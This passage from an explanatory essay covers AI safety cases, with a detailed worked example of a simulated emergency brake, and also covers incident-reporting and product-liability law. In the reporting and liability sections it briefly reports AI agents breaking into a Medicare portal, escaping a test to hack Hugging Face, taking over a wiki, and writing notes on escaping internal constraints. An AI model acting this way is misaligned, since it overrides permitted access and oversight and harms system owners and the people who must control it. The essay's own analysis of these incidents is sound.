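No search will find every failure, so a developer also needs a way to act on what it learns after release. Nolte and colleagues argue that in severe cases this must include grounding a whole fleet. The pharmacy could build in a way to switch off dose advice for a single medicine within minutes, and decide before release who has the authority to use it.

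## The safety case, worked through for an automatic brake

After searching for failures, a developer has to decide whether the system is safe enough to release, knowing that the search has probably missed some. A safety case is a written argument that the system is safe enough. It contains claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. "The car brakes for pedestrians" is too broad to test directly, so engineers divide it into narrower claims until a test or inspection can support each one.

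The usual definition of a safety case comes from a British military standard, Def Stan 00-56, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). The definition ties the argument to a particular use in a particular environment, so a good case for running a robotaxi in Phoenix would not justify running it in Atlanta.

Several industries adopted the method after disasters. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators show a regulator why their platforms were safe, instead of just following detailed rules.

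### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600 is a voluntary US standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Philip Koopman, the engineer who analysed Cruise's crash, led its development. The first edition did not prescribe technology or tests, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. It lists what a safety case must address and lets the developer choose most of the evidence. Under a draft of the standard, for example, a developer claiming that a car perceives its surroundings well enough had to provide at least the rates of missed objects and false detections (*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021)).

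The developer also defines what "safe" means in its own safety case. This lets the standard cover new technology, but a developer could set itself an easy target. The scope section of the standard's third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes the requirements as necessary "but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers a single learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

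1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet.
2. Turn them into requirements that engineers can measure.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Verify it on data that had no influence on training.
6. Install it in the system and test them together.

Each stage ends with an argument template for the engineers to fill in. The method takes the whole system's safety requirements as given, and the finished case includes an explicit assumption that they are correct. That is a big assumption, because most software-related aircraft accidents have come from faulty requirements.

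### From two hazards to measurable requirements

SMIRK is an emergency brake that exists only in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete AMLAS safety case for the brake's learned component, along with the code, images and test reports. They deliberately chose easy conditions: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at constant speed.

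The car's radar detects an object ahead and calculates how soon the car will hit it. If that time is under four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. When it finds one, a guard checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. If it does, and the detection doesn't break any of a few common-sense rules (for example, that pedestrians stay on the ground), the car brakes as hard as it can. At 70 km/h a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in most of the requirements.

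The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something else, which they call ghost braking. They rated a miss as more severe but easier to correct, because the driver can still brake but has almost no chance of counteracting sudden full braking. That reasoning assumes the driver is steering and watching the road, so it would be much weaker for a system like Autopilot, whose users often stopped watching.

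The top requirement is that SMIRK brakes "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" becomes a requirement to recognise pedestrians, and the "only if" becomes a requirement to reject objects unlike those in the training data. The team then added numbers, such as finding at least 93 percent of pedestrians within 80 metres. The team took the 93 percent from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that SMIRK could achieve it, but did not derive it from an acceptable rate of injuries. Meeting it therefore shows that the detector is accurate by that measure, but not how many people it would fail to protect.

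### Data from a simulator

The safety case requires the data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. To be complete, the images had to include, for example, pedestrians 10 to 100 metres away, at every angle and at speeds up to a run. For balance, the team roughly matched the age and sex of the pedestrians in the images to those of pedestrians killed in Sweden, but included more women so that the detector would not work worse for them.

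A script moved eight human figures through 616 scenarios each, or 4,928 in all. Another 100 scenarios used spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, which SMIRK should ignore. The team trained the detector on three of the figures and kept three others for the final verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers who had not helped develop the model ran that test. Holding back whole figures is much stricter than splitting the images at random, which can put nearly identical frames from the same scene in both the training and test sets.

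The weakest data are the examples of non-pedestrians. The simulator includes only what somebody scripts, whereas a camera on a real road records dogs, signposts and shadows even if nobody thought of them. Borg and colleagues consider it an open question how to specify such examples for simulated data.

### Test results

The verification used 208,884 images and gave these results:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the guard |
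|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | at most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last row has two limits because the paper is inconsistent. It requires that 99 percent of sequences have no more than one miss, which allows 1 percent to fail, but its results use a limit of 3 percent. With the guard, SMIRK meets the 3 percent limit but not the 1 percent limit.

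This measure is important because one missed image delays braking by only a tenth of a second, whereas several in a row can prevent it. If each image has a probability *p* of a miss, and misses are independent, the probability of at least two in five images is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ − 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴

With the guard, SMIRK missed about 2 percent of pedestrians within 80 metres, so the formula gives about 0.4 percent. The actual figure was almost six times as high, which means the misses tended to come in runs.

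### Whom the guard rejected

The guard is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image by about 97 percent and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds only familiar images well, so a large difference between the original and the copy marks an image as unfamiliar. The team first gave it the whole camera image, but the background outweighed the object, so they gave it only the area around the detected object. It was still unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects nearer than 10 metres.

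SMIRK cannot meet its limit on false detections without the guard. Within 80 metres, the guard removed 307 of the detector's 330 false detections, including every one caused by a geometric shape. But it also rejected 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, all within 50 metres. The paper does not identify which pedestrians these were, but readers can work it out from the published results. Each pedestrian figure appears in about 29,000 images at that range.

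| Figure | Correct detections the guard rejected | Share of close images |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 13 | 0.04% |
| Child | 203 | 0.7% |
| Male construction worker | 2,546 | about 9% |

The training data contained no construction workers, so the guard probably classed this man's clothes as unfamiliar. The miss rate for him alone would exceed the 7 percent limit. Borg and colleagues identified children as the most troublesome group, because the detector missed many of them at long distances, and showed that SMIRK still met its limits for them. They did not report the same check for the construction worker, and they concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, including one to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

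The guard's design makes a wrong rejection worse, because once the guard rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter and leaves the braking to the driver.

The team also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. SMIRK braked in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. Both collisions count as passes because the requirement was to start braking.

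Only four of these scenarios involved the construction worker. Even if SMIRK failed in 10% of encounters with him, it would have about a two-in-three chance of passing all four tests. The team reports that the 25 scenarios cover every pair of conditions, but six figures and five walking directions make 30 pairs, so some are missing. For example, the construction worker never walks straight towards the car.

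### The argument and its limits

Simplified, part of the finished argument looks like this:

- Claim: the recognition component meets its safety requirements in the stated conditions.
  - Assumption: those requirements are correct.
  - Claim: it recognises pedestrians when a collision is less than four seconds away.
    - Claim: it misses at most 7 percent within 50 metres.
      - Evidence: it missed 3.2 percent in the verification.
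    - Claim: it works whatever the pedestrian looks like.
      - Evidence: separate results for men, women and children.
  - Claim: it rejects objects unlike its training data.
    - Evidence: the guard rejected every geometric shape within 80 metres.
  - Claim: it still meets the requirements once installed in the car.
    - Evidence: SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians and in none of the 13 with shapes.

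Laying the argument out this way makes it easy to attack. The evidence about appearance is weak because the verification represented men with a single construction worker, whom the guard often rejected. The claim about unfamiliar objects rests on four kinds of geometric shape.

The top claim covers only one component of a simulated car, and Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. All the simulated pedestrians gave the same radar signal, and the system was not designed for people sitting or lying in the road. The case is already long for a single pedestrian on a sunny day, and a company that wanted to sell such a brake would have to extend it to night, rain, traffic and crowds.

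### What outsiders can check about Waymo

Waymo has published more about its methods than about their results. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) explains how the company structures its safety case but calls itself "a methods paper, not a results paper". *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) sets out the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve a release. Waymo (2025) said that no company in the industry had previously shared so much detail about its safety processes.

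The criteria are sensible and fairly specific. One compares how well the software avoids collisions with how well a modeled driver who is sober and watching the road would avoid them, which is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's crash comparison. Another sets targets for how often cars stop needlessly or get stranded. A third covers traffic rules, partly by measuring how often the cars obey a rule when they encounter it.

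The 2025 paper omits the targets and benchmarks, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on how to measure the remaining risk. That is a good reason not to propose a minimum for every company, but it does not explain why Waymo can't state its own targets and results. Some of Waymo's other papers explain how it sets particular targets.

The school-bus defect shows why the missing numbers matter. Waymo published the criteria a few months before it released the August 2025 software that drove past loading buses, so that software presumably had to meet them. At a stopped school bus, the criteria on blocking traffic conflict with those on traffic rules. An outsider can't tell whether Waymo had a separate target for school buses, how many encounters it simulated, or how the August software performed in them.

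Because SMIRK's evidence is public, readers can find the inconsistent limit, the missing pairs and the rejected construction worker. Companies have reasons to avoid this scrutiny. SMIRK's industrial partners worried so much about liability, even for a brake in a simulator, that the team removed most of the record of which partner had contributed what. A company could instead show the full case to independent reviewers in confidence, but the public would then have to trust the reviewers.

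### Cars that take instructions

SMIRK's safety argument works because its detector performs a single task, and engineers can measure how well it does so. Newer driving systems often combine perception and driving in one model. A vision-language-action model, for example, takes in camera images and written instructions and produces both driving actions and an explanation of them.

A car that takes instructions from passengers can fail by obeying a dangerous one, such as an order to reverse while somebody is standing behind it. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) propose two reusable arguments, one that the car rejects dangerous instructions and another that it follows safe ones. They divide each argument by situation, such as overtaking or waiting at an intersection, and apply both to SimLingo, a model that drives in a simulator.

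The second argument is necessary because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. The paper justifies it partly by the penalty points that SimLingo would otherwise collect in the simulator, but a better reason is that ignoring a passenger's order to stop could also be dangerous. The harder problem is that people can phrase an instruction in countless ways, and the same words may be safe or dangerous depending on what is behind the car. Dividing the argument by situation organises the tests but doesn't limit what passengers will say.

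### General-purpose models

General-purpose AI fits the method even less well. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so they can't list its hazards from a design. Many tasks have no agreed right answer. And when a company builds on another firm's model, that model may change without notice, leaving the company with evidence about an earlier version of its product.

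Their templates therefore allow other kinds of claim. A developer might argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that a safeguard blocks its use, or that the system is no worse than what it replaces. They illustrate the approach with an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders.

Each kind of claim has a weakness. Testers may miss an ability that a more skilled user later finds. A comparison with current practice is useful only if somebody has measured that practice, which hospitals often hadn't done before adopting Epic's sepsis alerts. Evidence about how a model behaves is weaker if the model can detect that it is being tested. Lee and colleagues want developers to update the case continuously from monitoring data, which at least lets them notice when a claim stops being true.

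Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, prefer to rely on the model as little as possible. They argue that the safety case should rest mainly on simpler guards around the model, because testing alone can't show that failures are extremely rare and nobody thoroughly understands large neural networks. This would suit the pharmacy chatbot, where ordinary software can block any dose above the maximum. It is harder for a car, because the guard must also be able to detect pedestrians. SMIRK's guard was itself a neural network, trained on the same three figures as the detector.

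### Paperwork in place of safety

The best-known failure of a safety case involved an aircraft with no AI. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The fire probably started when fuel reached a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, with help from the Ministry of Defence and an independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found the safety case full of errors. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, and the work had become an exercise in producing documents.

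Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard-analysis method STPA, considers this a natural result of asking people to argue that their system is safe. Because of confirmation bias, they tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Leveson would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe, starting early enough to change the design.

Favarò and colleagues acknowledge the problem and hope that publishing Waymo's method will help. Publication may stop the company from choosing a favourable method after seeing the results, but it doesn't let anyone else see the unfavourable results.

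SMIRK's safety case partly fits the pattern Leveson describes, although the team was unusually open and had nothing to sell. The team looked closely at the results for children because the overall scores pointed to a problem there. A reviewer whose job was to show that SMIRK was unsafe would probably also have asked which people the guard was rejecting.

### Recording the doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 to make that reviewer's job part of the safety case. The people writing the case must record defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. They must then resolve each one or explicitly accept it as a residual risk.

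For SMIRK, one defeater would be that the guard may reject people whose clothes do not appear in the training data. The team could check this by counting rejections for each figure, and would find the doubt justified. They could then train the guard on more kinds of clothing and test it on figures left out of training. If they released the system without doing so, the document would show that they knew about the problem and accepted it. This makes the method useful for judging responsibility after a crash, because a developer could not claim that nobody had thought of the danger.

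The aim is that no credible new information would overturn the decision. That seems unachievable for most learned components, given the National Academies' finding that developers can't check some of the central assumptions before deployment. The method also can't force people to write down the doubts that matter. A team under pressure could record twenty weak objections, rebut them all, and produce a more convincing document without making the car safer. Doubts from outsiders who gain nothing from the release would be more useful.

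*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, applies Assurance 2.0 to a driving system based on end-to-end AI. It lists confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the method's remaining weaknesses. To avoid gaps, the researchers examine each phase of the system's life under six headings, including people, materials and environment, and record the arguments in spreadsheets that software could turn into diagrams. This should make a large case easier to keep up to date, but it would also make it easier to produce the kind of paperwork that failed to protect the Nimrod's crew.

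### Whether safety cases reduce harm

There is little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, as Leveson has also complained. Industries have often adopted them after a disaster, along with new equipment, training and inspectors, so a later fall in accidents doesn't show which change was responsible. Civil aviation achieved its very good software safety record mostly through detailed standards, which suggests that an industry can become very safe without relying mainly on safety cases.

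There is better evidence that preparing a safety case can uncover problems. When SMIRK's team formally inspected its requirements, the reviewers added two, one requiring the detector to work for pedestrians of any size and the other for pedestrians of any appearance. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the Nimrod's fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He made that judgement with hindsight, but the danger was in the aircraft's design, where a proper examination could have found it.

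Researchers could test the method more directly by giving several teams the same system with known faults, asking only some of them to write a safety case, and counting the faults each team finds. They could also vary who reads the safety cases. If most of the benefit comes from a critical reader with access to the evidence, a company that keeps its safety case private loses much of that benefit.

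## What the law requires developers to find out and report

A company can usually keep its safety case private without breaking the law, and in many industries it doesn't have to write one. Legislators have begun to change this. Some new laws require developers to look for failures before release, and others require them to report failures afterwards. Much older rules on defective products make developers pay for the harm their products cause. These duties affect one another because a developer can report only the failures it has found, and an injured person's lawyers can use those findings as evidence against it.

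### Looking for risks under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes close to legally requiring developers to understand how their systems fail. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a provider can't excuse missing a foreseeable risk by saying it didn't look for it. The provider must consider misuse as well as intended use, test the system against metrics chosen in advance, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It must repeat this work throughout the system's life, using data from monitoring.

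The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation that, according to Cooley, came into force on 27 July. Article 9 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as software for emergency triage. For AI built into regulated products, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives a date of 2 August 2028. It explains that companies were meant to have technical standards to work from before the duties began.

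Even then, Article 9 will not cover several of the systems whose failures are best documented. The Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval laws. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on what its provider intends it for, so a general chatbot does not become high-risk because suicidal people confide in it. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately assess "systemic risks", but that term refers to large-scale harm, and it is unclear how far it covers bad advice to one person.

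### Self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for the whole car. The government must write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a stricter standard than the average driver used in Waymo's crash comparison. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the person in the driver's seat is immune from most driving offences while the car is driving itself. Withholding safety information from the regulator is a crime, and senior managers can be prosecuted for it as well as the company. In Cruise's case, the penalties fell on the company. In 2025 the government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

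Britain also has an older and broader duty. As Ryan and colleagues explain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 protects anyone an organisation's activities may affect, and an organisation that fails to manage the risks to them can face criminal penalties. Official guidance treats assessing risks in advance as a fundamental part of complying with the Act.

In January 2026 a United Nations working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving that requires a manufacturer to present a safety case, pass an audit of how it manages safety, and monitor its vehicles in use. The United States had no federal requirement for a safety case at the start of that year, but the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in 2026, proposed one.

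### What developers must report

Reporting rules differ most in what counts as an incident.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's standing order | Serious crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, such as those that kill someone or set off an airbag | 5 days |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for some major disruptions |
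| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents involving the most powerful models | 72 hours |

NHTSA's crash-reporting order has produced much of the public evidence about Autopilot and robotaxis. It also gave the agency grounds to fine Cruise for failing to report that one of its robotaxis had dragged a pedestrian. But the order covers only crashes, so it did not require Waymo to report its school-bus violations.

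SB 53, which California's governor approved in September 2025 (California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025)), mainly addresses catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a framework for managing this risk, which *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. "Critical safety incidents" include harm from such a catastrophe, and loss of control of a model if this injures or kills someone. They also include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Dangerous advice from a chatbot to one teenager would probably not count as a critical safety incident.

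According to CounselStack, a report must give the incident's date, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly, and say whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The last item matters because companies often use unreleased models internally. The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and critics told CalMatters (2025) that the law does not provide full public visibility. From January 2027, the office must also report to the legislature every year on the incidents it has reviewed (*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

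Illinois goes further on verification by requiring large developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones, to have an independent audit every year starting in 2028. An auditor could ask how quickly a developer notices that something has gone wrong, which reporting deadlines don't control.

### The Medicare breach

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by choosing its own steps. In June 2026 OpenAI's researchers asked one to study spending on medicines. It broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government found no evidence that the agent reached personal information. Nobody was hurt, so the breach is closer to Waymo's school-bus violations than to the crash in Tempe, but reporting rules should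 still bring this kind of warning to a government's attention.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages released to Australia's parliament.

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
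| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

None of the four rules in the earlier table would clearly have made OpenAI report the breach sooner. The breach involved neither a car nor a high-risk system under EU law. It injured nobody, so it would have been reportable in California only if it showed the kind of deception the law covers and a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In July, other OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said that even this did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. New York's law would probably lead to the same result, because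 its legislators planned to align it with California's.

If the deadlines had applied, OpenAI would have missed both. Counting from 12 August, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 15 August and California's 15 days on 27 August. But all these deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach. Even if it had met the 72-hour limit, Australia would have waited 57 days instead of 83. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Coker that the biggest lesson was how long both sides took to detect the breach.

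The report also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI wrote to a public tip inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). Services Australia then took four days to confirm the weakness and longer to tell the prime minister's office. A report under SB 53 would have gone to an emergency office in California, which does not run the portal.

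Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reported on 24 August that OpenAI had asked California that month to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed. By then, OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach, but the company did not tell Australia for another two and a half weeks. It later apologised and announced an Australian task force (The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026)).

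The Australian government now plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents or for refusing independent checks of their models. The plan has few details so far. A government review recommended that officials consider time limits for reporting, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this created no duty and set no start date. A time limit would help more if developers also had to monitor agents while they work, since OpenAI found this breach by reviewing billions of past runs.

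### Paying for harm in the United States

American product law varies by state, but many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), a summary of the law by judges, lawyers and academics. It calls a design defective if "a reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. A product can also be defective because it lacked reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced those risks. Some courts ask instead whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

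The alternative-design test is hard to apply to the inside of a neural network. To prove that better training data would have made a car detect a pedestrian, an expert may need to retrain the model, using data and computers that only the developer has. The test is easier to apply to the ordinary rules around a network, because those can be changed without anyone explaining how the network works. Uber could have removed its one-second braking delay, Tesla could have stopped drivers from clearing a suspension with the gear selector, and Cruise could have kept its car still after a collision.

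California makes the plaintiff's task easier still. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), its Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who shows that the design caused the injury can shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer. The manufacturer, which has the test results, must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

### The EU's new liability directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, including software used online. American courts are still deciding whether to do the same in lawsuits over chatbots. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Liability is strict, and an injured person can claim for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.

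Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier when the company holds the evidence. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The court must then presume that the product was defective if:

- the company does not disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
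- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

The presumption about obvious malfunctions may not help someone harmed by a functional insufficiency, because nothing has malfunctioned. But if technical complexity makes a defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

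If a provider skips the risk analysis that Article 9 of the AI Act requires and the system then injures someone, the claimant can argue that the provider broke a safety rule and that the court must therefore presume a defect. Injured people can't rely on a rule that does not yet apply, so the postponement of Article 9 also delays a useful argument for them.

The directive also covers updates. A company can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product, but not if the defect came from an update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A regression like Waymo's would fall under this rule. Releasing a better version does not by itself make the old one defective, which should keep companies from holding back improvements for fear of admitting fault. A court could still find the old version defective for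 other reasons.

### When nobody could have discovered the defect

A company has a defence if "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence carries over from the 1985 law that the directive replaces, although countries can exclude it in some cases. For software that stays under the company's control, the relevant knowledge includes what researchers learn after the sale, so a developer can't rely indefinitely on the tests that existed at launch.

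The word "objective" narrows the defence. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice explained that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, rather than what the manufacturer knew or what its industry usually did. A developer that never ran a well-known test could not use its ignorance as a defence.

How much protection the defence gives AI developers will depend on how courts describe a defect. If each dangerous reply from a chatbot is a separate defect, nobody could have discovered most of them, because the number of possible conversations is too large. But testers could have found the defect if it is described as safeguards weakening over long conversations. The second description makes more sense, because it identifies something a developer can change, and because the first would give the strongest defence to developers of the most unpredictable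 systems.

### Whether liability rewards not knowing

A developer that looks for failures creates evidence that it knew about them. In August 2026, state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) says the company was "on notice of the risks" because of earlier warning signs, including notes in which an agent had explained how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. A company that had kept no such records would have been harder to accuse. Knowing about a danger also makes punitive damages more likely, since US courts usually reserve them for conscious or reckless disregard of it. Punitive damages made up most of the jury's award against Tesla in the Key Largo case.

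Even without punitive damages, not looking can be the cheaper choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden flaw has a 20 percent chance of causing $20 million of harm, or $4 million on average. A search costs $400,000 and finds the flaw half the time, and repairing it costs another $400,000. If injured people can prove their claims only one time in four, the company expects to pay:

- without a search, 0.25 × $4 million = $1 million
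- with a search, $400,000 + 0.5 × $400,000 + 0.5 × $1 million = $1.1 million

The company saves $100,000 by not searching, although the search would cost $600,000 on average and prevent $2 million of harm. If every injured person could prove a claim, the company would expect to pay $4 million without the search and $2.6 million with it. In this example, searching is cheaper for the company if claimants win more than 30 percent of the time. The EU's presumptions, which are written to help claimants, should therefore also encourage developers to search.

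The law also discourages companies from staying ignorant of defects. Negligence depends partly on what a company should have known. In a 1983 case against General Motors, a US federal court held that a carmaker can't avoid its duty to recall vehicles by declining to conclude that they are defective. Federal courts also don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove that the earlier design was defective, so a company can fix a problem without the fix being used as evidence of the defect.

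A careful search can also help a company in court. Ryan and colleagues describe how a British court may use a safety case to establish how a risk arose and whether each person did their job. They argue that it would be unreasonable to hold someone liable if they had demonstrably followed good practice. That argument works well in negligence cases, but proving it was careful helps a defendant less under strict liability.

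American law seldom requires a manufacturer to look for failures after a sale. The Restatement recognises a duty to warn customers about dangers that the seller later learns of or should learn of, but according to its commentary, constant monitoring is too costly to require in most cases. That reasoning made sense for ladders and lawnmowers, but it is much less persuasive for a robotaxi or a chatbot, whose developer already collects records of how it behaves.

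Companies can be tempted to hide failures they have found. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed an earlier incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki site, only after Reuters had published it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Aviation regulators reduce this temptation by treating honest reports leniently. Under a long-standing US scheme, pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a regulatory penalty, though not for accidents or crimes. AI regulators could offer similar leniency for near misses while keeping full liability for injuries.

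Australia is considering a harsher remedy. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a possible "failure to prevent" offence for companies that took no reasonable steps to prevent harm their models caused. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Such an offence would give developers a strong reason to look for failures, because a documented search would be their best evidence of reasonable steps. It could also make them more reluctant to report failures voluntarily, unless the law gave them credit for doing so.

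### The case against prescriptive rules

Many companies accept that they should look for failures but object to laws that tell them how. Nolte and colleagues, who include engineers from Mercedes-Benz, the truck maker MAN and the chipmaker Infineon, argue that rules and standards for AI overlap and define AI inconsistently. They call the AI Act's definition "extremely broad and partially blurry", since it could cover a complicated program with hand-written rules. They warn that these inconsistencies can put companies in tightly regulated markets at a disadvantage. Product law already expects manufacturers to keep up with the state of the art, so a detailed statute could hold engineers to outdated methods.

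The EU's postponement partly supports them, because legislators had set deadlines before the standards were ready. A rule can also become irrelevant quickly. A rule requiring two employees in every test car might have saved Elaine Herzberg in 2018, but it would be useless for a robotaxi that carries no staff.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes a dilemma in which acting early may lock in ineffective policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. It supports SB 53's compromise, in which developers design and publish their own safety practices and officials check whether the claims are true. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

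This approach lets outsiders check whether developers keep their commitments. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, possibly in breach of SB 53. But companies that fear such complaints can also respond by committing to less.

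The objection to prescriptive rules is strongest for test methods and numerical targets, which depend on the technology and on how people use it. It is much weaker for basic duties such as keeping logs, preserving them after an accident and warning people at risk. For example, a law could require a developer to notify the owner of any computer system its agent breaks into, through a contact that someone monitors around the clock, without specifying how the agent works.
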